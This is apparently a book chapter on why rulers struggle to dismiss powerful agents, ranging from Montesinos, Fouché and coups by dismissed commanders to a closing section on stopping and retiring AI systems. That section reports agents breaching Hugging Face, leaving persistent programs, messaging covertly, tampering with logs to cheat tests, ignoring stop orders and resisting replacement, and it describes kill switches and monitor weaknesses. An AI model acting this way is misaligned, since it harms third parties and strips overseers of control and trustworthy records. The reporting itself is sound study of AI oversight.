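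Montesinos paid politicians, judges and television owners to support Fujimori. He asked for receipts and secretly filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to estimate what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
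| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges |
| Largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because many of their receipts are missing.

Politicians were cheap to bribe because Montesinos could choose among them. After the 2000 election, Fujimori needed ten more votes for a majority in Congress, and Montesinos could seek them from any of the 69 opposition members. He paid 12 of them to change sides and another five to stay in their parties as informants. But he had to bribe the owner of every popular television channel, because any one who refused could expose the whole scheme. Each owner could therefore demand much more.

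The tapes proved that the people Montesinos paid had broken the law. McMillan and Zoido argue that Fujimori could not fire him because the tapes also gave him the power to destroy the president. But the videos also showed Montesinos handing over the cash, and McMillan and Zoido note that he could use the threat only if everything collapsed. Even without the threat, Fujimori had ample reason to keep him for most of the decade, because Montesinos controlled the army and helped Fujimori win a third term.

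That changed on 14 September 2000, when opposition politicians showed a video of Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken the tape from his office. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had never bribed, broadcast it repeatedly. He warned the other television owners that they would fall with him, but they soon showed the video too. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire".

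Until the broadcast, Fujimori could protect himself by keeping Montesinos. Afterward, keeping him was also dangerous because the whole country had seen what Montesinos did, so Fujimori had a stronger reason to get rid of him. But Montesinos now had much less to lose by releasing the other videos, which made his threat more believable.

Fujimori paid Montesinos to leave. On 22 September officials took $15 million from the treasury, supposedly for army operations on the Colombian border, and delivered it to Montesinos a few hours before he flew to Panama. Global Issues' *PERU* (2009) reports that Fujimori said at his trial that Montesinos and the military leadership were plotting a coup, and that Montesinos was "literally selling his departure". The lead prosecutor said that Fujimori had bought Montesinos's silence. Both may be right, since Montesinos had the generals on his side as well as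 the tapes. The court convicted Fujimori of embezzlement, even though he had returned $15 million to the treasury that November.

If Fujimori was buying silence, the silence did not last. More videos appeared, and he fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police in Venezuela later arrested Montesinos, who testified in his own trials that he had made the payoffs on Fujimori's behalf, according to CTV News' *Fujimori sentenced to 6 years, fined $9 million*. Fujimori claimed at one trial that he knew nothing about the money and that Montesinos was buying support for a coup against him.

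A president can also survive the release of his secrets. In 2000 an opposition politician in Ukraine published recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass his opponents and manipulate an election. Thousands of people protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido point out that Fujimori was already weak, because the economy had slowed and his last election had been blatantly rigged. An official who relies on a secret may therefore misjudge how much harm releasing it would do.

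### Fouché, whom Napoleon dismissed twice

Joseph Fouché resisted dismissal early in his career. In 1798 the French government removed him as ambassador in Milan, but in the confusion of the time he held on to the post for a while and intrigued against his successor, according to *Joseph Fouché, duc d'Otrante*. He became minister of police in July 1799, a few months before Napoleon seized power.

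Napoleon had a firmer hold on the state. In September 1802 he removed Fouché by abolishing the police ministry, and compensated him with money and a seat in the Senate. He brought him back in July 1804. He dismissed him again on 3 June 1810, after Fouché had made secret peace approaches to Britain. *Anne-Jean-Marie-René Savary* gives the same date for Savary's appointment as his successor, so the police had a new minister that day.

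Fouché kept some of his papers and falsely claimed to have burned them. Napoleon furiously demanded them back, and Fouché fled to Italy. He considered sailing to America but returned to France and lived quietly in Provence. The papers gave him something to bargain with, but they did not get him his ministry back.

Fouché had few ways to use the secrets he held. Napoleon controlled the newspapers and the army, and faced no election in which a scandal could defeat him. Fouché had also voted to execute King Louis XVI in 1793, so he had much to fear if Napoleon fell and the king's family returned. Napoleon's offer of the governorship of Rome gave him another reason to leave office quietly.

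When Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, he needed experienced allies and made Fouché, whom he had dismissed, minister of police again. *Joseph Fouché, Ministre de la Police* dates the end of this term to 22 June 1815, the day Napoleon abdicated after Waterloo. Fouché had helped press him to abdicate, and then led the provisional government. He did Napoleon more harm in office, at a moment of weakness, than he had done with his papers after his dismissal.

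### Threats that nobody spoke

An unspoken threat leaves little evidence in the archives. Hoover's surviving files can show what he knew and sometimes whom he told, but not why he told them. A memo informing a president of a rumour about the president's private life would read much the same whether Hoover meant it as a service or as a warning.

The Nixon tapes are unusual because Nixon, who may have had reason to fear the secrets Hoover held, was recording himself. They show that on two days in October 1971 he took seriously Hoover's power to harm him, and that he had other reasons to hesitate to remove Hoover. They do not show that Hoover had threatened him, but parts of both recordings are inaudible or withheld from the public.

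Historians can look for indirect evidence that Hoover's secrets protected him, such as a president who planned to replace him, received a damaging memo and then dropped the plan. That evidence would be weak if an election was approaching or Hoover had just won praise for solving a famous case, since either could also explain the president's decision. Finding no threat in the files proves little, because Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed some of them and a careful blackmailer would not put a threat in writing. But a theory that treats missing evidence as a sign of the blackmailer's skill can never be disproved, so it needs some support from what the targets said and did.

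Montesinos's threats became public because his protection had failed. His bookkeeper stole the tape, and afterwards the people around Montesinos had reasons to talk. If his tapes had stayed in his office and he had retired on good terms with Fujimori, historians would probably know him as a powerful adviser and be unable to tell whether the president had ever feared him.

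## Commanders who turned on the ruler who could dismiss them

A commander's soldiers can make a ruler hesitate to dismiss him, even if he holds no secrets. Elected leaders in Pakistan, Mauritania and Niger lost power to commanders whom they had just dismissed or were reportedly about to dismiss. Other rulers removed commanders who were at least as dangerous and stayed in power. The outcome usually depended on whom the other officers obeyed in the first few hours.

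### Pakistan, October 1999

Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, made General Pervez Musharraf head of the army in October 1998. They fell out the following summer over a failed military operation at Kargil, in Kashmir. At about 5 p.m. on 12 October 1999, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka, state television announced that Sharif had replaced him with Ziauddin Butt, the head of the main intelligence agency.

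The timing made it hard for Musharraf to give orders, but his generals were on the ground and refused to obey Butt. That evening they sent troops to the television station and to Sharif's house. Officials had barred Musharraf's airliner, with about 200 people aboard, from landing at Karachi. It landed shortly before 8 p.m., after soldiers had seized the airport. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) reports that the army held all the key state buildings within 17 hours of the announcement and had arrested Sharif and Butt.

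The dismissal set off the coup, but the generals may have prepared for it. Shahid Aziz, one of the officers involved, later wrote that Musharraf and a few colleagues had agreed before the trip to overthrow Sharif if he tried to remove the army chief. If so, announcing the dismissal at a different hour would not have helped Sharif much. He needed the support of the generals near the capital before he announced it.

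Sharif had reason to think he could dismiss Musharraf. A year earlier he had pressed Musharraf's predecessor, Jehangir Karamat, to resign, and Karamat had done so without resistance, with only a few months left to serve. By Musharraf's account, the army felt humiliated and was unwilling to accept this a second time. A principal who has dismissed one agent easily may overestimate his power to dismiss the next.

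### Mauritania, August 2008

Sidi Ould Cheikh Abdallahi won Mauritania's presidency in 2007, after a period of military rule. On the morning of 6 August 2008, he dismissed several senior officers by decree, including General Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who commanded the presidential guard and had helped lead a coup three years earlier. Soldiers of the guard arrested Abdallahi within hours.

The officers' first broadcast statement declared the dismissals void, which is unusually direct evidence of their motive. But they and President Abdallahi had been struggling for control for months. Two days before the decree dismissing them, 48 members of parliament had left his party, and his supporters blamed the generals. Abdallahi may have acted because he already expected a coup, in which case the decree mainly affected when it happened.

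### Niger, July 2023

General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded Niger's presidential guard since 2011 and had helped defeat a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before President Mohamed Bazoum took office. On the morning of 26 July 2023, his guards detained Bazoum in the presidential palace. Officers announced on television that night that they had taken power, and on 28 July Tchiani declared himself the country's leader.

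The regular army could have attacked the palace, but on 27 July its command backed the coup. Its chief of staff, Abdou Sidikou Issa, said he wanted to avoid a deadly confrontation. Bazoum was a hostage, so any rescue attempt might have killed him. A presidential guard is poor protection against its own commander partly because it is closer to the president than any force that could rescue him.

Tchiani's motive in Niger is less certain than the motives in Pakistan or Mauritania, because Bazoum had announced no dismissal. People close to Bazoum told journalists that he was about to replace Tchiani, but Tchiani said he acted because of the country's worsening security. Other reports linked the coup to a quarrel over oil between Bazoum and his predecessor, Mahamadou Issoufou, who had appointed Tchiani. If Tchiani expected to lose his post, he had the same reason to act first as the general in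 the earlier example, but historians have only indirect evidence of what he believed or what Bazoum had decided.

### Forces told to join the regular army

A ruler can take away a commander's power without taking away his title. On 10 June 2023 Russia's defence ministry told all volunteer units fighting in Ukraine to sign contracts with it by 1 July. The order would have ended the independence of Wagner, a private army owned by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Prigozhin refused the next day, and President Putin publicly supported the ministry two days after that.

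On 23 June Prigozhin accused the ministry of attacking Wagner's camps and announced a march against the ministry's leaders. The next morning his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several aircraft and drove towards Moscow. That evening he turned them back, about 200 kilometres from the city by his count, under a deal the president of Belarus had arranged.

Prigozhin said two days later that he had marched to stop the destruction of Wagner, which would have ceased to exist on 1 July. He had also complained for months about ammunition and the defence minister, but the deadline explains why he acted in June. The ministry had left him three weeks to decide whether to sign its contract or fight. He died on 23 August in a plane crash that the Kremlin denied causing.

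Sudan's Rapid Support Forces had a similar dispute with the army, over a longer timetable. President Omar al-Bashir formed them from militias in 2013, partly to protect himself from his own generals. In April 2019 their commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, joined those generals in removing him.

A plan for civilian rule in Sudan, signed in December 2022, required the army to merge with Hemedti's Rapid Support Forces. The army wanted the merger done in about two years, and Hemedti wanted ten. Two deadlines for a final agreement passed in early April 2023 while both sides moved troops. On 15 April they began fighting in Khartoum, which started a civil war.

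Each side says the other fired first, so the motive is uncertain. Hemedti had reason to fight before the merger weakened him, and the army's leaders had reason to fight before he grew stronger.

### Tiberius and Sejanus

By AD 31, Sejanus had commanded the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, for about sixteen years, and the emperor Tiberius had retired to the island of Capri. Tiberius secretly appointed a new commander, Macro, who reached Rome on the night of 17 October with a letter for the Senate.

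Macro told Sejanus that Tiberius's letter to the Senate would give him new powers, so Sejanus went in to hear it. Outside, Macro showed the guards his own appointment, promised them money and sent them back to their camp. Men of the city's night watch took their place. The letter rambled through other business before denouncing Sejanus. The consul had him arrested, and he was dead by the end of the day.

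Secrecy would not have been enough for Tiberius to remove Sejanus without Macro, the new commander of the guard. By the time the guards learned that Sejanus had fallen, they had already left the building where the Senate was meeting, and they had Macro to obey. When Sharif dismissed Musharraf, he also named a successor, Butt, but Butt had to win the army's obedience after Musharraf's generals had heard the news.

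Most of these details come from Cassius Dio, who wrote nearly two centuries later and liked dramatic stories. Tacitus's account of the day is lost. Dio adds that Tiberius did not entirely trust his plan and had ships waiting in case he had to flee.

### Ferdinand and Wallenstein

The Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand II dismissed his general Albrecht von Wallenstein twice. The first time was in 1630, when the German princes demanded it, and Wallenstein retired to his estates without resistance. Swedish victories then left Ferdinand needing an army, and Wallenstein was the man who could raise one, so Ferdinand recalled him with wider powers.

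By the winter of 1633–34 Wallenstein was negotiating with the emperor's enemies. Historians still disagree about whether he meant to betray Ferdinand or to force a peace on him. In January 1634 nearly fifty of his officers signed a promise to stand by him, which gave Ferdinand reason for alarm.

Ferdinand signed an order on 24 January that removed Wallenstein and released his officers from their duty to obey him, but kept it secret. His agents had already won over several senior generals, including Matthias Gallas, who was to take command, and Ottavio Piccolomini. They spent the following weeks securing the loyalty of regiments. When the dismissal became public in mid-February, most of the army obeyed Gallas. Wallenstein fled to Eger with a small escort, and officers in imperial service killed him there on 25 February.

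The signed promise gave Wallenstein little protection, because an officer's reasons for signing it depended on his believing that everyone else would keep it. Once he suspected that Gallas and Piccolomini had changed sides, he had equally good reason to break it. Ferdinand's delay gave his generals time to spread that suspicion without starting a battle. The delay was also dangerous, since a single colonel loyal to Wallenstein could have warned him.

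### A guard that killed one emperor and obeyed another

The Praetorians killed the emperor Pertinax on 28 March 193, 87 days into his reign. He had come to power when conspirators, including the guard's own commander, murdered Commodus. Pertinax promised the guards money, but he also tried to restore discipline after years of laxity. A few hundred of them marched to the palace and killed him when he went out to reason with them.

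The emperor Pertinax could dismiss an individual guardsman, but he had nobody to enforce discipline on the Praetorian Guard as a whole, because the guard was the only large body of troops in Rome. The guard killed him in 193 and then sold its support to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus.

Septimius Severus marched on Rome that summer with legions from the Danube. He ordered the Praetorians to attend him without weapons, surrounded them with his own soldiers and dismissed them all. He filled the new guard with men from his legions. Severus had enough other soldiers to enforce the guard's obedience, unlike Pertinax, who had probably needed it more.

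### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans depended on the Janissaries, a standing infantry corps based in Istanbul. In May 1622 the corps heard that Osman II intended to recruit a new army in Anatolia and Syria. The Janissaries revolted, deposed him and had him killed within days. Selim III built a modern army in the 1790s and lost his throne to a revolt in 1807.

Mahmud II became sultan in 1808 and waited eighteen years before moving against the Janissaries. In that time he placed loyal officers in the corps's command, strengthened the artillery and gained the support of the religious scholars. The Janissaries meanwhile fought badly against Greek rebels and lost much of their popularity in the capital.

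In late May 1826 Mahmud announced a new corps, to be drawn from the Janissaries and trained in the European manner. The Janissaries revolted on the night of 14 June, two days after drill began. The next day loyal gunners shelled their barracks, killing many of them, and on 17 June Mahmud abolished the Janissary corps.

The new corps was far too small and untrained to win this fight. Mahmud won because he already had strong artillery on his side. Osman, by contrast, had let his intentions become known before he had an army to protect him. Some historians suspect that Mahmud expected the revolt and wanted it, since it gave him grounds to destroy the Janissaries at once.

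### When dictators purge their officers

Political scientists have also studied purges and coups in larger samples. Sudduth asks why a dictator would dismiss powerful officers when they can see what he is doing and could overthrow him first. She argues that a purge is most likely to provoke a coup when the dictator most fears one, and so disputes the common assumption that dictators purge at those times. She also finds that other insiders usually see a purge happen, although some scholars had stressed secrecy. For example, Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle in front of a party meeting.

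In her model, the officers compare a coup's chance of success now with its chance next year. Suppose the chance is 0.2 today, because the army is in disarray, but will be 0.5 next year. The dictator can dismiss enough officers to lower next year's chance to 0.2, and the rest will tolerate it because waiting leaves them no worse off. If he lowers it further, to 0.15, they do better to attempt a coup today. If their chance was already going to fall by next year, they attempt a coup at once even if he dismisses nobody. The best time to purge is therefore when the officers are weak but expect to recover.

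Sudduth used news reports to test this on 438 leaders in 111 dictatorships between 1969 and 2003. She counted a dismissal as a purge only if the officer was popular enough to be a threat, opposed the dictator's policies, or was suspected of plotting. She found purges in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

She expected officers to be weakest just after a successful coup, when everyone has seen that much of the army supported the winner. The table compares dictators who took power in a coup with those who did not, using odds ratios calculated from her main estimates. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the two groups.

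| Year in power | Losing power to a coup | Purging officers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Third | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Sixth | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Those who seized power were safer from coups at first and purged more. The difference in coups is statistically clear for only about three years, and the difference in purges for about six. Sudduth did not count the punishment of officers who had fought against the coup, and the pattern held when she also left out purges of people close to the old government, which makes revenge a less likely explanation.

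She also found that dictators purged more when the predicted risk of a coup was below its usual level in their country. A risk one percentage point lower was associated with about 8 to 11 per cent higher odds of a purge. This is only partly a separate test, because her risk estimate already takes into account how the dictator came to power.

Severus fits the pattern closely, since he disbanded the guard as soon as he had taken Rome by force. The three modern coups are outside her sample. Sharif came to office through a contested election, so he doesn't meet her definition of a dictator, and the other two coups happened after 2003. They still resemble the pattern she found among rulers who did not seize power, who purged least early on, when they were in most danger. Abdallahi had been president for less than a year and a half when he dismissed his generals, and Bazoum for little more than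 two years when his guard detained him.

In one of Sudduth's estimates, dictators who purged had about 1.5 times the odds of losing power to a coup, but the margin of error runs from a modest reduction to nearly three times the odds, so the estimate does not establish that purges backfire. Even a precise estimate of no effect would not mean that an average ruler could purge safely, because the dictators who purged presumably did so when they thought the risk was low.

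Secrecy deserves more weight than Sudduth's model gives it, at least for a single dangerous commander. Tiberius and Ferdinand both relied on it. Sudduth does not deny that secrecy sometimes matters, and slowly purging many officers in public is a different task from removing one man who commands the troops nearby.

### Rival forces as a safeguard

A ruler can also build a second armed force to protect him from the first, which political scientists call counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies, and finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed where such forces exist. They work mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist a coup, and less by making it hard for plotters to coordinate.

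Members of a presidential guard or militia have reason to resist a coup to protect their own posts, because they can expect a new military government to disband their force or reduce its importance. Twelve of the sixteen attempts failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book. De Bruin also checked whether strong armies explained the results, and found that military strength was only weakly related to rival forces and to coup success.

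Rival forces do not deter coup attempts, however. De Bruin found that creating one raises the risk of an attempt in the following year. The Janissaries revolted in 1622 over a force that did not exist yet, and in 1826 over one that had barely begun to drill. In Sudduth's model, a general who sees a rival army in training has a reason to act now because he knows a coup will be harder next year.

It is hard to tell whether creating a militia provokes a coup attempt, because a ruler may create one after hearing rumours of a plot, and the attempt might have happened anyway. According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out. Jerg Gutmann, who reviewed De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, says his own research has left him unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would have liked to see whether her results on coup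 success change with a different measure of rival forces.

The type of force may matter. De Bruin found that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but found no statistically significant link for presidential guards or militarised police. Three of her four detailed cases fit this pattern. Rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and survived, while Mali's ruler created a militia and fell. But Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana fell after creating a presidential guard. Four countries are too few to settle the matter, and the statistical sample may have been too small to detect a link for guards or police.

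A rival force protects a ruler only if it expects to do worse under his successors, a weakness that a count of failed coups can miss. In Sudan in 2019, Hemedti could expect a large share of power in the new government, so he had little reason to defend Bashir. In Niger and Mauritania, the presidential guard itself carried out the coup.

De Bruin's book also finds that an armed rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to grow into a civil war. It contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the 1965 coup, which led to war. The fighting in Sudan in 2023 did not begin as an ordinary coup, but it had a similar cause, in that neither force could quickly defeat the other. Building a second army may make a ruler safer while putting the country at greater risk of civil war.

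Rulers can move against their commanders more safely at some times than at others. Kyzym argues in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* that dictators tend to strengthen rival forces after a failed coup, and finds a statistically significant but moderate effect. Timoneda and colleagues, who studied 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, find that dictators also gather personal power unusually fast after a failed coup. Both results agree with Sudduth's argument about timing, since a failed coup exposes the plotters and discourages potential allies.

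### What to do with a dismissed commander

A ruler who has removed a commander must decide whether to let him go home. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews, 2021) finds that dictators are more likely to purge the regime's first-generation members, who negotiated their positions from strength and have ties throughout the elite. *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, published by Political Violence at Glance, warns that those who escape prison may come back to trouble the ruler.

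The coup example suggested the opposite, because a general who expects prison has more reason to strike before he is dismissed. Both effects can be real, since the threat of prison affects what a commander does before he is dismissed, and imprisonment limits what he can do afterwards. Karamat left quietly and gave Sharif no further trouble. Gaafar Nimeiry, who took power in Sudan in a 1969 coup, dismissed three officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, later led a coup against him. It failed when forces loyal to Nimeiry fought back, and Nimeiry had al-Atta executed. Whether it is safe to leave a dismissed commander free depends largely on how many soldiers would still follow him.

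## Stopping and retiring AI systems in use

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. Ten days later it was still finding and shutting down a version of one of the models involved. Stopping an AI system can take several steps, because the same model may be running in many places, and programs it has started may keep running after it stops.

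### What has to be stopped

Suppose the mill's grain-buying program starts making bad purchases. The owner can end the session in which the program is working. She also needs to withdraw its credentials, such as passwords and card details, because another copy could still use them. If the fault lies in the model, the company that controls it has to stop offering it and secure its weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers could run the model again. Somebody must then find the remaining copies, the subagents and anything else the program left running. As the scholarship on AI agents showed, there may be no single party with the power to do all of this.

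OpenAI had to take all these steps. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff ended the test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 online folders that the agents had used to exchange messages. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work on the family of research models mainly responsible, and had locked the weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the research model at issue and of models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training.

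An agent can use what an earlier agent left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. Agents had also left a program on Hugging Face's machines, which checked for new commands every five seconds. A program like that can keep running after the model's developer shuts the model down, until the machine's owner removes the program.

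Hugging Face, the victim, acted first. It had caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By the time OpenAI warned it about two of the stolen credentials, Hugging Face had replaced them.

A developer cannot always undo what an agent has done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model with instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model also submitted them to a public contest, as the contest's rules asked. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it. That did little harm, but closing the submission would also have been too late if it had contained a customer's medical records.

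Copies of a model would be harder to find if the model made them itself. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60 per cent of its self-replication tests, though it thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

### Telling an agent to stop

The easiest way to stop an AI agent is to tell it to stop, but it may not comply. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest emails she could delete and to wait for her approval. By her account, it started deleting them anyway and kept going as she told it to stop from her phone. She had to run to the computer it was using and end the program there. She thought it had lost her instruction to wait when it shortened a long conversation to save space.

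The evidence is her own posts and screenshots, but she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. Her account also fits what OpenAI found with its long-running model, whose recall of instructions worsened as its sessions got longer. Training reduced the problem, but an owner still needs a way to stop the program without relying on its memory.

OpenAI has since built a system for stopping its research jobs, called Control Room. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that every research job has its own identifier, and the software running the model requests permission from Control Room before producing a response. If somebody has stopped the job, Control Room denies the request. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, no model covered by this rule can respond until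 it is working again, so an agent that disabled it would also stop itself.

A grain-buying agent that ordered a tonne of wheat every second could still order 35 tonnes before such a system stopped it, on top of whatever it ordered before someone decided to stop it.

### How long the developers took to notice

The incidents of 2026 give a rough measure of the time between an agent's act and its developer's knowledge.

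| What the agents did | When they did it | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took administrator control of an OpenAI server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days |
| Breached three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | Up to about 4 months |
| Reached the internet during OpenAI's training | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Probably under a day |

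The Anthropic row is the least exact because Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) gives the date the company disclosed the breaches, which it may have discovered earlier.

OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face if Hugging Face had not disclosed it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, and the following day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies then compared their findings.

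OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Its agents had been leaving each other messages on an internal server since 12 May, and around 26 May one of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. But in early July, its incident responders still did not understand the importance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

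Most of what is known about those weeks comes from OpenAI itself. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but only for 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. A summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the unauthorised exchanges, and that some agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to cheat in the test. If such attempts succeeded, a developer that relies on logs would learn less about what its agents did.

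The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because nobody can measure the delay for an undiscovered incident. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had been reviewing its models' past activity since July. In another case, OpenAI's models gained unintended access to Australian government websites. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly, according to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

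### An alert that did not stop the run

On 27 June a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to a security test in which agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The test continued until the agents' activity made the server unavailable on 4 July. Staff then discovered that the agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

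That decision looks worse in hindsight than it probably did on the day, since security staff see many harmless alerts. But wrongly continuing a test can cost far more than wrongly stopping it. If, for example, stopping a test for a day costs £10,000 and letting a real intrusion continue costs £2 million, the staff should stop the test whenever they think the chance of a real intrusion is above one in 200.

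OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule that comes closer to this. When the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, staff had needed a reason to stop the test.

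OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An earlier alert would have helped only if the staff had acted on it. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the decision to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems.

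A fast stop also depends on the monitor detecting what the agents do. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

### The pauses of 2026

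OpenAI has repeatedly shown that it can stop work on its most advanced models. Before the Hugging Face incident was known, it had paused employees' use of the long-running model that published results without permission, then restored limited access with a monitor that could interrupt a session. After the incident, it stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet until it had checked each kind of work separately. It also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

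On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access during training, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Early press reports linked this pause to separate incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

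OpenAI ended its September pause after 11 days and resumed training on 1 October, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). During the pause, it used its own AI agents to help test and repair its defences, and it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. But it did not announce the restart until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders who relied on its announcements could not have known that the pause was over.

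OpenAI says securing its research "incurred great cost and delays", but gives no sum. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not stay within its instructions well enough. It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

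On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the pause was not a response to an incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved to safety and security work, although smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference partly to commercial pressure.

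These pauses are good evidence that developers can still stop their own research, but weaker evidence that they can stop systems the public depends on, because neither company withdrew its main product. The longest delay lasted weeks or a couple of months, and both companies could expect to resume. A developer that had to stop its models indefinitely while its rivals continued would lose much more.

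### GPT-4o and its users

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, until then the default model. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others talked to it as a friend. They protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

OpenAI risked losing subscribers when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many users cared more about how GPT-4o talked to them than about how well it answered, and GPT-5, though more capable, did not talk to them the same way. By the usual measures, the dismissal cost was low, because OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model and had already switched everyone to it, so moving took no effort.

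OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though that could have been hundreds of thousands of people. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then, most users had spent six months with newer models. OpenAI also had stronger reasons to retire GPT-4o, because plaintiffs in several lawsuits alleged that the model had encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

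Users' opposition can make an AI model harder to withdraw even if the model itself does not resist, as happened with GPT-4o. Because developers train models partly on what users like, they may unintentionally make a model harder to withdraw. They can reduce this problem by letting users try a replacement before withdrawing the old model.

Even the second withdrawal was partial, because OpenAI initially left GPT-4o available to software developers who used it in their own products. People who had lost access to it in ChatGPT might still have been talking to it in one of those products.

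### Keeping models after retirement

A developer can stop offering a model without deleting it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model expressed about future models, though it did not promise to act on them.

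Anthropic gave several reasons for making retirement less final. Some of its models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and it hoped the change would give future models less reason to do so. It also wanted to help users who were attached to a particular model and researchers who wanted to study old ones. It added that models might have interests that matter morally, though it was uncertain about this.

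Rather like the general's pension, the promise to keep the weights makes dismissal less bad for the one dismissed. It could help, since models in Palisade's tests resisted more when they were told they would never run again. But storage doesn't help a model that resists in order to finish its task, since somebody else will have finished or abandoned the task before the model runs again. Developers would need to test whether telling models about the promise changes how the models behave.

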